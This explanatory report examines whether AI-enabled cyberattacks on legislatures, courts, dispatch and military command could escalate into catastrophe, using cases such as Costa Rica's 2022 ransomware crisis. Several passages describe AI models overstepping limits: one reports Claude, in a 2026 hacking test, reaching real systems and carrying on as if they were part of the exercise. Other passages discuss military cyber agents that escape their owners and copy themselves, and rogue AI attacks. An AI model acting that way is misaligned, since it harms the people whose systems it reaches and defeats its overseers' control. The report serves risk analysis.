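# Could an AI-enabled cyberattack on government and military systems cause a catastrophe?

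## The claim and the steps it depends on

A cyberattack is an attempt to steal from, damage or disable computer systems, and governments and armed forces have been among the targets for decades. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) risk argue that future attacks could do far worse than past ones. They argue that malicious software with AI built into it, or intrusions run entirely by AI, could disable parliaments, courts, emergency services or military command, and that the damage could grow into a catastrophe. The argument often skips quickly over how that growth would happen. A parliament can still function without email, and much more would have to happen before a server failure led to a million deaths.

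### Four targets and the networks they use

A legislature passes laws, approves spending and oversees the executive. When its computers fail, harm comes slowly, because members can still meet and vote by a show of hands, and existing laws stay in force while staff rebuild the systems. The outage becomes serious if it coincides with a deadline, such as an expiring budget or a vote on emergency powers.

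Courts issue orders that others act on the same day, such as orders to keep someone in custody or to stay away from a former partner. If a court loses its case files, people start being harmed within days, mostly one at a time.

Emergency dispatchers take calls, find the address and send the nearest crew. In a cardiac arrest or a house fire, a delay of minutes can be fatal. A dispatch failure can therefore kill people on its first day, although the number of urgent calls in the area limits the death toll.

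Military command passes information up and orders down. A unit can lose its network for a day in peacetime with little harm to anyone, but in a war the same loss can kill people within hours. Commanders of nuclear forces may have only minutes to judge a warning. A dispatch outage causes harm soonest, but of the four systems, only military command controls weapons that could kill a million people in a day.

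An attack on any of them begins with an intrusion, meaning unauthorised access to a computer system, whether or not the intruder then damages anything. Intruders often get in through a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its set-up. A patch is an update that removes the flaw, and a system stays exposed until somebody installs it. Many intrusions end in data theft. Others cause disruption, which means people lose a service they depend on. Ransomware is malicious software that causes disruption by locking data or systems until the victim pays. A worm copies itself from machine to machine without human help, so it can reach victims its author never chose. An AI agent is an AI model that plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools, so it can do much of an intruder's work. A fallback is a backup system or manual procedure that keeps a service going when its computers fail, such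 as a dispatcher's paper cards and radio.

The harm a cyberattack can do depends on which network the intruder reaches. Office networks carry email, payroll and case files, and they have many connections to the internet. Machine-control systems run physical equipment such as pumps, circuit breakers and radio masts, so an attack on them can break things and injure people. The usual precedent is Stuxnet, a worm against industrial control systems that came to light in 2010. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) cites reports that the worm put 1,000 centrifuges out of use at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Isolated classified networks, which hold armed forces' most sensitive plans and traffic, have no ordinary connection to the internet. They are harder to enter, but an attack can still get in through files that people carry across the gap.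 Hackers who enter a defence ministry may have reached only its office network, so a break-in alone is little evidence that the ministry has lost its ability to give orders.

### From an intrusion to mass harm

For an intrusion to end in catastrophe, a chain of events has to hold:

1. The attacker gains access to a system that matters.
2. The access leads to disruption, and a service stops.
3. The fallback fails too, or wears out before repairs finish.
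4. Many systems fail together, so that neighbours cannot help one another.
5. Mass harm follows, through lost services, through the loss of government itself, or through war.

The probability of the whole chain is the probability of the first step multiplied by that of each later step, given the steps before it. If each of the five steps had an even chance once the earlier ones had happened, all five would happen about 3% of the time. The even odds are only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. Because all five steps must happen, even strong proof that AI can break into computers settles only one of the five probabilities. The later steps may be more likely than they look, though, since an attacker skilled enough to get into a ministry may also be skilled enough to find its backups.

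The fourth step usually needs a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail at once because they share a flaw, a supplier or a component. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could fail or do harm, applies this idea to AI, arguing that the failures of essential institutions may no longer stay isolated if those institutions come to depend on shared models or infrastructure. It adds that no property like this shared dependence is enough to establish an existential outcome.

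Chin describes a shorter chain, in which the hazard is a model with offensive cyber skills, the event is an attack, and the consequences include damage to critical infrastructure and worse international conflict. Chin notes that most people do not regard cyber risks as catastrophic, and that cyberattacks lead to harm less directly than biological weapons because the harm depends on the target. Chin also classes cyber offence as a "linear" risk, one in which cause leads straightforwardly to effect. That fits a single attack on a single victim, but the joint failures in step four look more like Chin's non-linear class, which draws on Charles Perrow's theory that small faults in complex, tightly coupled systems can interact and bring down the whole system.

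The branch that leads to war can skip some of the steps. A state that finds intruders in its command network may conclude that an attack is coming, even if all its systems still work and every backup is sound. This branch depends on escalation, a response more severe than the act that provoked it, such as armed force in answer to a cyberattack. The other two branches take time. Lost services kill large numbers of people only if water, heat, medicine or food stay out of reach for weeks over a wide area, and a government is lost only if its officials cannot rebuild it.

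Advanced AI would most directly affect the first and fourth steps, because cheap skilled labour would allow more intrusions and many copies of one agent could attack many victims at once. It is harder to see how AI would affect fallbacks that work without computers, such as paper maps.

### Three possible attackers

In the simplest case, the attacker is a person, a gang or a state using AI as a tool. Officials worry most about this kind of attacker. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners, 87 percent of whom serve or have served in the US government. Adversarial misuse was among the top three threats from AI for 72 percent of respondents. But human attackers have reasons to hold back, because criminals want victims who can pay and states have to consider retaliation.

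A military AI agent that its owner can no longer control would lack those reasons. Dubber and Lazar, two researchers at the Australian National University, make the fullest case for worrying about such an agent in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025). They argue that losing control of an armed robot resembles an industrial accident because the robot runs out of fuel and ammunition, whereas software needs no such supplies and can copy itself. They expect states to build these agents anyway and aim them at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening civilian life is a strong means of coercion. Smaller powers without nuclear weapons might also want a "cyber dead hand", an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the government or cuts it off. Both motives push states to field agents before testing them fully.

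In June 2025, Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous cyberweapon. They held that existing AI tools could already handle most stages of an attack with little or no help, but were weakest at the last stage, where the agent must carry out its mission in a messy real network. In their worked example, an agent wipes an electoral commission's records shortly before a vote, timed so that the paper fallback fails. The example illustrates the first three steps of the chain well, but it ends with a wrecked election. Their case for catastrophe depends on the further claim that agents built to attack infrastructure would spread beyond control.

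Owners could lose control of an agent if its goals differ from its operator's (misalignment), if an adversary exploits it, or if failures arise among several agents working together, according to an article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy.

The third attacker is a model that pursues its own aims, with no state or criminal behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. Players acting as the US president's senior security advisers had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The exercise assumed the attack, so it can help show how a government might respond but not how likely such an attack is.

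People easily mistake a milder problem, a model pushing an assigned task too far, for this third case. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes a 2026 hacking test of Anthropic's model Claude. The instructions stated that there was no internet access and set no limits on what the model could touch. Claude encountered real systems and continued as though they were part of the exercise. This kind of overreach can do real damage, but the aim came from the people who assigned the task. Clearer instructions or a properly sealed test might have prevented the trouble, but they would not help much against a model pursuing a different aim.

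### An early version of the argument

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) sorts several dozen scenarios by how powerful the AI is and whose agency causes the harm. The categories of agency include human error, human malice, people who accept a small chance of disaster for private gain, the AI's own goals, and the interaction of many parties, as in an arms race. In this scheme, the first two attackers above belong mainly under human agency, at least until the military agent escapes its owner's control, and the third belongs under the AI's agency.

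The part on cyberattacks deals with "narrow AI", meaning systems that may surpass humans in one field, such as finding vulnerabilities or writing deceptive emails, but lack general intelligence. A computer virus with such skills could adapt to many kinds of hardware and trick people into installing it. They argue that it would become a global risk if the machines it infected were spread across the world or could act across it. They also claim that as power generation, transport and food production lose their former ability to run without computers, switching the computers off would leave people without food, heating and medicine.

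Turchin and Denkenberger judged that a virus confined to one domain would probably not cause an extinction-level catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would require many viruses at once, or a single one able to reach almost every computerised system and built to do the greatest possible damage. Gradual progress would give defenders time to prepare, and people could turn the most exposed systems off. A sudden breakthrough or a synchronised surprise attack would remove both protections.

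They make an exception for nuclear control, where a virus could put the world at risk by reaching only a few systems, because each one matters so much. They add that nuclear decisions are already made within minutes, a timescale poorly suited to human judgement, and that quick human intervention has stopped past computer errors from starting a war. The exception is in slight tension with the rule, since nuclear control is itself one domain, but the two are consistent if a nuclear war could end civilisation without killing everyone, which their definition of catastrophe allows for.

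The paper catalogues scenarios and leaves their relative probability to later work. It claims that an attack on one domain is survivable, that attacks on many domains together may not be, and that nuclear weapons are a separate case.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Whether an attack could cause a catastrophe depends partly on how much harm counts as one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) set the minimum at a million deaths or 100 billion dollars for its survey of 272 experts. Other writers chose very different minimums.

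| Source | What counts as catastrophic |
|---|---|
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Human extinction or the end of civilisation |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | More than 10 million deaths |
| Chin | For example, several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm of other kinds |
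| Dubber and Lazar | Enormous losses from an event of low or unknown probability |

The last definition comes from the legal scholar Richard Posner, who placed the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed roughly 230,000 people, near the lower end of the scale. An attack could therefore meet Dubber and Lazar's definition with a quarter of the deaths that Saeri's panel had in mind, while a war that killed five million people would still not meet Turchin and Denkenberger's. So two writers can expect the same events and still disagree about whether AI cyberattacks are a "catastrophic risk".

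A workable threshold for catastrophe in attacks on governments is a million deaths or more, or the lasting collapse of a state. Collapse is included because a state can fall apart without a death toll that anyone can attribute to the attack. Whether the collapse lasts also matters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates severe disruption from catastrophe, and catastrophe from a collapse that permanently removes the capacity to recover. It treats evidence for severe disruption as much weaker than evidence for permanent collapse. The lower end of the scale is also unsettled. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, one of the questions that dominated discussion was when a wave of AI-enabled attacks stops being a routine problem and becomes a national crisis.

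### The estimate from 272 experts

The number people are most likely to quote for this risk comes from the survey by Saeri and colleagues. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them finished all three rounds, held between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks. Experts rated severity only for the risks in which they claimed expertise, and 84 did so for "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm".

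Each of them divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. The mean probability assigned to a catastrophic outcome was 21.0 percent (95 percent confidence interval 15.1 to 27.5) if organisations and governments carried on as they were, and 12 percent if they took practical and cost-effective precautions.

The interval shows how much the panel's average might change with a different sample of experts. The true chance could lie outside it, and the researchers describe the figures as summaries of belief. They also warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030, but for a much higher threshold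 of around 800 million deaths, so the two sets of figures are hard to compare.

A bigger problem is that the 21 percent covers more than cyberattacks on governments. The category includes malicious software, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear arms. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at least as high as the probability of any one of them, so the figure sets an upper limit on the cyber part but no lower limit. An expert who feared engineered pathogens and considered cyberattacks a nuisance could have answered 21 percent, and so could an expert with the opposite view.

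Because of the money threshold, a wave of attacks that cost 120 billion dollars and killed nobody would also count as a catastrophe. During piloting, Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold from 10 billion dollars because some estimates of current damage already exceeded it. Even so, one panellist wrote that cyberattacks already do more economic damage each year than the catastrophic level, which the panellist put at 20 billion dollars a year (equivalent to 100 billion over five years). On that reading, ordinary cybercrime is already causing a catastrophe. Yet the same panellist thought such attacks were probably recoverable with preparation, whereas the word "catastrophe" suggests damage that is hard to recover from.

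The category covers people who deliberately use AI as a weapon, so it also leaves out most cases involving two kinds of attacker. Harm that could equally arise from misuse, misalignment or accident falls under a separate category, "dangerous capabilities", which scored 21.5 percent. A military AI agent out of its owner's control would fit better there, alongside persuasion, deception and weapons design. Adding the two figures would double-count the overlap between them.

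Saeri's team grouped the risks this way because a finer division would have overloaded a panel that already had 24 risks to rate. Other surveys also group risks broadly. Among the practitioners Tkeshelashvili and colleagues questioned, 26 percent gave an AI-caused catastrophe before 2050 at least a one-in-ten chance. That question improved on Saeri's by counting only deaths, but it covered every way AI might cause them.

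*Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on how to analyse the risks of the most advanced AI, explains why the routes need separate treatment. It lists disruption of critical infrastructure, compromise of energy systems, biological risks and military escalation, and says each has its own causal path and perhaps its own distribution of losses. For example, a pathogen can keep spreading after its maker has stopped, whereas a power cut usually ends when engineers restore the supply, so an average of their losses would not describe either.

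A forecasting question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative comes closer to isolating the cyber route. It covers AI-enabled cyberattacks that target infrastructure and that credible sources attribute to a state. Its definition of "AI-enabled" is broad, so an attack can qualify if AI-written phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords, played a substantial part in it.

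## Attacks on governments, parliaments and courts: Costa Rica in 2022 and after

In April 2022 a criminal gang began locking the Costa Rican government's computers, and three weeks later the country became the first to declare a national emergency over a cyberattack. Few cases come closer to the scenario in which attackers disable a whole civilian government. Because the gang broke into important systems and stopped them, the case is most useful for testing the later steps in the chain, from the failure of backup arrangements to mass harm.

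### Tax, customs and pay

The gang, Conti, had links to Russia and had extorted about 180 million dollars from its victims the year before. It entered the finance ministry's network with stolen login details, put malicious software on one machine and spread from there, according to Americas Quarterly's *The Dramatic Cyberattack That Put Latin America on Alert*. The article draws on an interview with Jorge Mora, the official who led the response. Ministry staff had spotted the intrusion two days before Mora heard of it, but thought they could deal with it themselves.

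By the early hours of 18 April the gang had encrypted the ministry's files and disabled its customs and online tax return systems. Attempts on other public bodies followed almost every day until 2 May, according to Mora's timeline in Q Costa Rica's *Conti's Attack Against Costa Rica Sparks a New Ransomware Era*, a reprint of a WIRED article. Some of the attempts failed. Rodrigo Chaves, who became president during the attacks, counted 27 targeted bodies and called nine of them "very affected". Later accounts often confuse the two numbers. Vergara Cobos (2024) writes in *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets*, a World Bank study, that more than 20 agencies were crippled, which is hard to reconcile with Chaves's count of only nine "very affected" bodies.

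Conti demanded 10 million dollars, then 20 million. Costa Rica never paid, and the gang published 672 gigabytes of stolen files.

On 20 April the ministry's head of technology admitted that the ministry had backup copies of its data but no alternative system to keep services going while it recovered, according to *Tras más de 72 horas, Hacienda desconoce impacto y alcance del hackeo* (2022), a report on the news site AmeliaRueda.com. The lack of an alternative system explains much of what followed. Goods still had to be cleared through the ports, but customs staff took about ten days to introduce a paper import form, and each form then took days to process. Importers and exporters ran short of shipping containers.

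The tax authority had an easier fallback, because a government sets its own deadlines and can suspend them. On 12 May it took emergency measures to protect pending procedures, according to the Dirección General de Tributación's *Resolución DGT-R-047-2022* (2022). The accounting firm EY told clients that time limits for online tax procedures began to run again from 26 June. Much of a ministry's work can wait if the law allows it, so legal powers like this can be part of a country's cyber defences, though people seldom think of them that way.

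The finance ministry pays public employees, and in May the government had to arrange advances for 3,160 teachers whose pay had not arrived, according to CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, an entry in a legal database run by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. One teacher, aged 33, told the Associated Press that his parents and brother depended on him (Local 10, *Costa Rica chaos a warning that ransomware threat remains*, 2022). After a later attack on the health service stopped sick pay as well, the national ombudsman, the Defensoría de los Habitantes, heard from people, most of them ill, who had fallen behind on rent, loans, utility bills and food. This hardship is real, but a government can largely repair it once it starts paying again.

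### An emergency during a change of government

The attack came three weeks before President-elect Chaves was due to take office. The outgoing president, Carlos Alvarado, said it was meant to threaten the country's stability during the transition. Chaves took office on schedule on 8 May and announced the national emergency at his first government council, according to The Record's *Costa Rica's new president declares state of emergency after Conti ransomware attack*. He soon said the country was at war.

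Mora thought the emergency decree made things worse because it put emergency forces with no cybersecurity training in charge. Mora's team of five had been sleeping in four-hour shifts and met its successors only once, on the Friday before the inauguration. Mora had an obvious stake in this account. Still, the two delays Mora described, the warning that staff kept to themselves and the minimal handover, had little to do with how sophisticated the malware was.

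### Hospitals return to paper

On 31 May a different gang, Hive, attacked the Costa Rican Social Security Fund, which runs most of the country's public health care. The Tico Times' *Hacking of Costa Rican Social Security Fund Affects Hospital* reported that staff at a hospital in Heredia noticed information seemed to be missing from patients' files, and that the fund ordered its systems disconnected. Hive reportedly asked for 5 million dollars in bitcoin, and the government again refused to pay.

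Leandro Ulloa (2023), in *Ataque cibernético al Hospital Ciudad Neily, Caja Costarricense Seguro Social, acciones realizadas*, counted damage to 847 of the fund's 996 servers and infections on 9,600 of its 39,650 computers and tablets, or about a quarter. Early press reports put the share of damaged servers at roughly half. The fund had started to install a protective program after the April attacks, using licences that Spain donated. Every infected machine at Leandro Ulloa's own hospital either lacked the program or had an out-of-date version.

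That hospital, in the town of Ciudad Neily, has 77 beds and serves about 50,000 people. Its managers shut everything down, met to assess the damage and decided which patients they could not send home. Emergency, inpatient and surgical staff switched to paper charts. Radiographers used portable X-ray units because the larger machines needed the network. Laboratory staff processed samples by hand, and pharmacists filled each prescription the next day. Surgeons performed only day cases and priority operations, and managers messaged one another on WhatsApp because they had no email.

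Nationally, the fund had rescheduled 34,677 appointments by 6 June, about 7 percent of the total, while 484,215 went ahead. A spokesperson said that hospital and emergency services were running normally, although laboratories, imaging, pharmacies and operating theatres faced some disruption. The accounts report no deaths from the attack, but this is limited evidence that none occurred, because delayed scans and missing drug histories could raise mortality slightly without anyone being able to identify a particular victim. Leandro Ulloa's study describes one hospital's response but does not measure patient outcomes.

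Falling back on paper may have worked partly because staff had used it recently. Costa Rica's constitutional court ordered the health fund to build an electronic record in 2012, after a man lost two specialist appointments because his paper file had gone missing. The fund finished the rollout only in September 2018, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's case study *Costa Rica's Unified Digital Health Record (EDUS) System*. When the computers failed less than four years later, many nurses and doctors had worked on paper before, and the fund could start printing its discontinued forms again. A hospital whose staff have never kept a paper chart would probably find the switch harder. Turchin and Denkenberger worried about a similar loss of ability in power and food supply.

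### What the attacks cost and how long recovery took

| Service | Stopped | Returned | In the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs system | 18 April | 24 June | Paper forms, after about ten days |
| Online tax filing | 18 April | 26 June | Suspended deadlines |
| Electronic health records | 31 May | Most centres by late August | Paper charts |

The customs date comes from EY's *Costa Rica reopens Customs Information System* (2022). Sources differ slightly on how long the health records were offline. The Council of Europe's *Costa Rica, breve reseña sobre el incidente, tratamiento y respuesta* says the health platforms were off for about two months. Q Costa Rica's *CCSS enables EDUS in health centers after almost three months* reports that 130 of 147 centres were equipped to use the record again after almost three months. The shorter figure may run only until the first centres came back.

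Estimates of the cost vary far more. Local reports of trade losses range from 38 million dollars a day to 125 million over the first 48 hours, and the higher figure came from the country's chamber of foreign trade within two days of the attack. The World Bank study puts the whole loss at 2.4 percent of annual economic output, or somewhat under 1.7 billion dollars. Multiplying even the lower daily figure by the 67 days the customs system was shut gives about 2.5 billion. That is surely too high, because paper forms let some goods through and many delayed containers arrived later. The rating agency Moody's, in its *Government of Costa Rica FAQ on the sovereign credit implications*, still expected a budget deficit close to its earlier forecast of 4.8 percent of output. A budget deficit does not measure lost output, but one that stays close to forecast does not suggest a state in danger of collapse.

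Even if the attack cost 1.7 billion dollars, about sixty attacks of that size would be needed to reach the 100 billion dollars that Saeri and colleagues used as their financial threshold. But a loss of 2.4 percent of the economy would count as a bad recession in many countries, so an attack whose losses are very small by global standards can still do great harm to a small state.

Much of the state kept working. The new legislature took its seats on 1 May, a week before the new president took office. Emergency wards stayed open. No police force, court or dispatch centre appears among the named victims, and Costa Rica has no army whose command an attacker could disable. Conti had urged residents to hold rallies and said it would overthrow the government by cyberattack, but neither the rallies nor an overthrow followed.

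That failure is limited evidence of what a cyberattack could do to a government, because the attacker was probably posturing. AdvIntel, a security firm that followed Conti from inside the gang's networks, believed that Conti was already winding up its brand and wanted a spectacular attack as cover. A gang that wants a ransom also has reason to keep the victim's data recoverable. An enemy that wanted to bring down the government might have attacked the backups or the police.

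The case also shows where AI could make a difference. Conti moved from one institution to the next over two weeks, and Mora credited help from the United States, Spain and private companies with blocking many of its later attempts. An attacker running many AI agents might have tried to break into all 27 bodies on the first night, before anyone could pass on a warning. The foreign helpers were available because they were not under similar attack at the time. AI could also help an exhausted team of five, and it is hard to say which side would have gained more. The paper forms, the suspended deadlines and the inauguration would have worked the same way against an attacker using AI.

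### Can an attack stop a parliament?

In spring 2015 intruders broke into the network of the German parliament, the Bundestag, and copied emails and other documents, but the parliament could still meet and vote. Press reports put the amount copied at about 16 gigabytes. The intruders also accessed an email account belonging to the office of Angela Merkel, then chancellor. Germany and the European Union later blamed Russian military intelligence.

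The administrators could not be sure they had removed the intruders from individual machines, so they decided to rebuild central parts of the network. They waited for the summer recess and switched the system off for several days from 20 August. The theft did not stop the Bundestag from legislating in the meantime. It passed a law on IT security on 12 June and met on 19 August to approve a third loan package for Greece. The theft could still have done harm for years, since private correspondence can be used for blackmail and to influence elections.

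Attackers have come closer to stopping a parliament elsewhere, though only briefly. In May 2021 somebody flooded Belnet, the network that serves Belgium's public institutions, with junk traffic, and about 200 organisations lost some or all of their internet connection. Several parliamentary committees had to call off their sessions because they were meeting by video during the pandemic and could not safely meet in person instead. One postponed a hearing on China's treatment of the Uyghurs. In December 2021 ransomware hit the agency that runs computers for Virginia's state legislature, including the system for drafting bills, but the legislature still opened its session on time in January.

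No well-documented cyberattack appears to have stopped a national parliament's legislative work for more than a few days. To do so, an attacker would probably have to strike when members could not meet in person, perhaps during an epidemic or a war, and when they faced a deadline they could not move.

### Courts: lost access and stolen secrets

In October 2023 an attack forced the courts of Kansas to take their shared computer systems offline. Courts in 104 of the state's 105 counties lost electronic filing and online case records. Judges kept hearing cases, and clerks accepted documents on paper and by fax. Johnson County, the most populous, was unaffected because it had not yet joined the shared system. Though this was accidental, it illustrates how using different systems limits how far a single failure can spread. District courts began to get their case records back in December, and electronic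 filing followed in January 2024. The attackers had also stolen data, some of it confidential.

Attackers also hit Brazilian courts 13 times between 2020 and 2022, halting services, postponing cases and putting evidence at risk, Americas Quarterly reports. On a much smaller scale, an internet outage in Radford, Virginia, closed the circuit court's offices in September 2026, while emergency calls and early voting continued. City officials had not established whether an attack caused the outage, according to Topping (2026), in *City of Radford, Virginia, investigates possible data incident after outage*.

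During a court outage, a judge can still sign a protection order by hand, but if the clerk cannot enter it in a database, a police officer in the next county may not find out about it. More people are exposed to this sort of harm each week the outage lasts, though courts can limit the number by handling urgent cases first, much as the hospital in Ciudad Neily did.

Stolen court records put different people in danger, and returning to paper cannot protect them once a thief has the files. In August 2025, after press reports of a breach, the US federal judiciary acknowledged "escalated cyberattacks" on its electronic case-filing system. The system held sealed documents as well as public ones, including unserved warrants, secret indictments and papers that could identify informants. *The New York Times* reported evidence that Russia was at least partly responsible. Federal courts stayed open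 throughout, and an ordinary litigant might not have noticed anything, but an informant named in a sealed file could be in danger for life. Several courts told lawyers to stop submitting sealed documents through the system, so paper became the safer primary format for them as well as the backup.

A leak like this can get people killed, but roughly no more than the number the files could put at risk. It is hard to see how that could lead to a million deaths. Slower damage is more plausible, as informants stop coming forward and prosecutions of gangs or foreign agents become harder.

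### The FBI's crime database

In November 2026 hackers apparently got into the National Crime Information Center, a database that the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) runs and American police forces use to share records. Police officers use it at traffic stops to check whether a car is stolen or a driver is wanted. It also lists missing people, suspected terrorists and people under protection orders (Sabin, 2026, *Latest hack of FBI puts personal records at risk*).

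Very little else is confirmed. Greig (2026), in *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center*, cites unnamed sources who dated the attack to Thursday 19 November. ABC News' *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026) reported that the scope was unclear and that the bureau had declined to comment to the Associated Press. Sabin notes that a breach does not necessarily mean the hackers reached or copied the entire database. Nobody had publicly identified them, and none of these reports describes altered records or police losing access.

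The incident came during a series of computer failures at US agencies and companies. Officials attributed the failures to routine upgrades and security fixes, and the Associated Press found no immediate sign of a connection. Ma (2026), in *After the 'Black October' hacking spree, another wave of cyberattacks*, describes the incident as part of a wave of intrusions that autumn.

A record in the database does not by itself give an officer grounds to act. The officer must first verify it with the agency that entered it, so anyone who planted a false arrest warrant would also have to deceive that agency, which has its own files. This check protects well against false additions but much less well against deletions. If a hacker deleted a real warrant, an officer at the roadside would see nothing, have no reason to call anyone and probably let the driver go. Stealing a copy of the database also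 causes harm, since a fugitive could learn what the police know.

### Ukraine's registers under attack in wartime

The outages described so far happened in countries at peace, where staff had time to rebuild. Ukraine was in the third year of Russia's full-scale invasion when an attack on 19 December 2024 forced its justice ministry to suspend about 60 state registers, which record births, deaths, marriages, companies and property ownership. Without them, notaries could not complete many property sales, businesses could not register changes, and several services on the government's phone app stopped. Registry offices recorded births, deaths and marriages on paper.

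Olha Stefanishyna, the justice minister, blamed Russia. A pro-Russian hacking group claimed to have deleted the data and backup copies held in Poland, which, if true, could have left Ukraine without an authoritative record of who owned what. The ministry said its data was safe and restored the registers in stages, starting with the most needed. It reported that all of them were working again in the second half of January 2025, about a month after the attack. That recovery makes it unlikely that the hackers deleted everything they claimed to.

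Ukraine recovered faster than Costa Rica had, despite the war. It had dealt with Russian cyberattacks for a decade, while some Costa Rican institutions had nobody working on cybersecurity. The registers also handle work that is usually slow. A family that cannot complete a house sale before Christmas has a serious problem, but the army does not need the land register to fight, and the government kept working. A longer outage could have helped Russia mainly by damaging the economy and weakening confidence.

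### Altered records and lost legitimacy

These cases support the view that slow institutions tolerate outages well, but falsified records are harder to handle. People notice an outage within hours and switch to paper, whereas they keep relying on a register if its false entries look genuine. If those entries survive for long enough, the backups will contain them too. The register's keepers can restore it easily if they know the last date on which it was correct. Otherwise, any entry made since the intrusion could be false.

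Proven examples of falsified government records are few and small. In January 2023 a man in Kentucky used a doctor's stolen login to enter Hawaii's death registry and certify his own death, largely to avoid paying child support. Other government databases then listed him as dead. A court sentenced him to nearly seven years in prison in 2024. The case shows how a false entry can spread between linked systems, which many countries have been building. Costa Rica's health record system, for example, sends death certificates directly to the electoral tribunal, which keeps the civil register and the electoral roll. A false death entered at a hospital could in principle remove a living voter from the roll.

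The breach of the US federal courts may have involved tampering on a larger scale. One unnamed source told Politico, which broke the story, that hackers had tampered with about a dozen case dockets in a single district. A second source knew of no tampering but considered it possible. A dozen dockets is a tiny part of the federal caseload, so the claim, if true, matters mainly as evidence that somebody had the access to tamper with court records and wanted to do so.

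An attacker who alters a handful of records may go unnoticed for years, but does limited harm. Altering thousands of land titles or criminal records would do much more, and would also bring thousands of complaints from people whose deeds, letters and court orders show something else. Privately held paper copies are a fallback that intruders cannot reach over a network, but they offer less protection each year as more people keep only a digital copy or rely on the state to keep it for them. AI could make large-scale tampering harder to detect by producing many individually plausible changes and forged documents to support them. It could also help auditors compare registers and find entries that do not match.

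An attacker who wants people to distrust records may not need to alter any of them. According to Brazil's electoral court, attacks on its counting system during the 2020 regional elections only delayed the results. Brazilians were used to results within minutes of the polls closing, and Americas Quarterly reports that the delay alone left them deeply suspicious. In Ukraine's presidential election of May 2014, officials found and removed malicious software shortly before it would have put a false winner on the election commission's website. Russian state television broadcast the false result anyway. The true count stood, partly because Ukrainians vote on paper and officials could point to the ballots.

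A loss of legitimacy comes closer to a catastrophe than any outage described here, because a state can collapse when large groups stop accepting who is in charge. A cyberattack alone would not cause this. The losing side in an election would have to believe the vote was stolen, enough of its supporters would have to act on that belief, and the courts and the army would have to divide or stand aside. In a country already near that point, a cyberattack might supply the pretext. Costa Rica's experience offers little evidence about this danger, because its presidential run-off took place on 3 April, two weeks before Conti locked the finance ministry's files, and nobody disputed the result.

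## Attacks on emergency dispatch: Suisun City in 2026 and the CrowdStrike failure of 2024

An ambulance service can't postpone its work until its computers are restored, as Costa Rica could with its tax deadlines. By a common medical estimate, the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by 7 to 10 percent with each minute without resuscitation or a defibrillator. The danger of a dispatch outage therefore depends on how much of the work of sending help can continue without computers.

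### From a call to a crew

When someone in the United States dials 911, the phone network uses the caller's location to choose among roughly 6,000 emergency centres. It sends the chosen centre the address of a landline or the estimated location of a mobile phone. A call-taker confirms the address, asks what has happened and types the answers into dispatch software, which lists the free crews and suggests the nearest. A dispatcher then sends a crew by radio, and the details often appear on a screen in the vehicle. Police officers may also look up the address or the people involved.

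| Link | What it usually runs on | What people do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Call routing | Phone companies' networks, often serving a whole state | Use another phone number, a text message or a neighbouring centre |
| Location data | The phone network and its databases | Ask the caller |
| Dispatch software | A city's office network or a supplier's servers | Write on paper cards |
| Radio | A separate radio network, often serving a county | Use mobile phones or direct radio contact |
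| Police records | State and national databases | Phone another agency or go without |

Most of these fallbacks are quick to start, though asking for an address does not work if the caller cannot speak. The weak point is often the dispatch software, because it may share a network with much less urgent services. After intruders attacked Hayward, California, in 2023, the city had to restore an internal network that carried both its dispatch software and other departments' systems, according to the City of Hayward's *Hayward municipal computer network restored following disruptive cybersecurity event* (2023). An intruder who gets in through a permit office may thus be able to reach the 911 centre, though radio is usually harder to reach this way.

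### Suisun City moves its dispatchers

Suisun City, in northern California, has about 30,000 residents. At about 5:45 a.m. on Friday 7 August 2026, malicious software infected its systems and affected 911 routing, police and fire dispatch, and records, according to Suisun City's *Cybersecurity Incident Updates* (2026). The city shut down its whole network to contain the software and preserve evidence. Michael Elm, a city spokesman, said the network shuts down automatically when it detects an intruder, according to KQED's *Suisun City Declares State of Emergency After Cyberattack*. At least part of the disruption therefore came from this defensive shutdown, which took the dispatch software offline.

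KTVU's *Suisun City cyberattack forces closure of City Hall, 911 re-routing* reported that Suisun City's dispatchers moved to the county sheriff's dispatch centre in Fairfield and answered the city's calls from there. The county had to provide working equipment, but the dispatchers still knew the city's streets.

Officials reported no harm to anyone. The police chief said that officers and firefighters were responding normally, and Elm said that dispatchers had never lost the ability to answer 911 calls. The city said that the attack hit 911 routing, which could also be true if calls switched to the county before any went unanswered. Call logs could show whether that happened, and comparing response times before and after the attack would provide better evidence than these statements.

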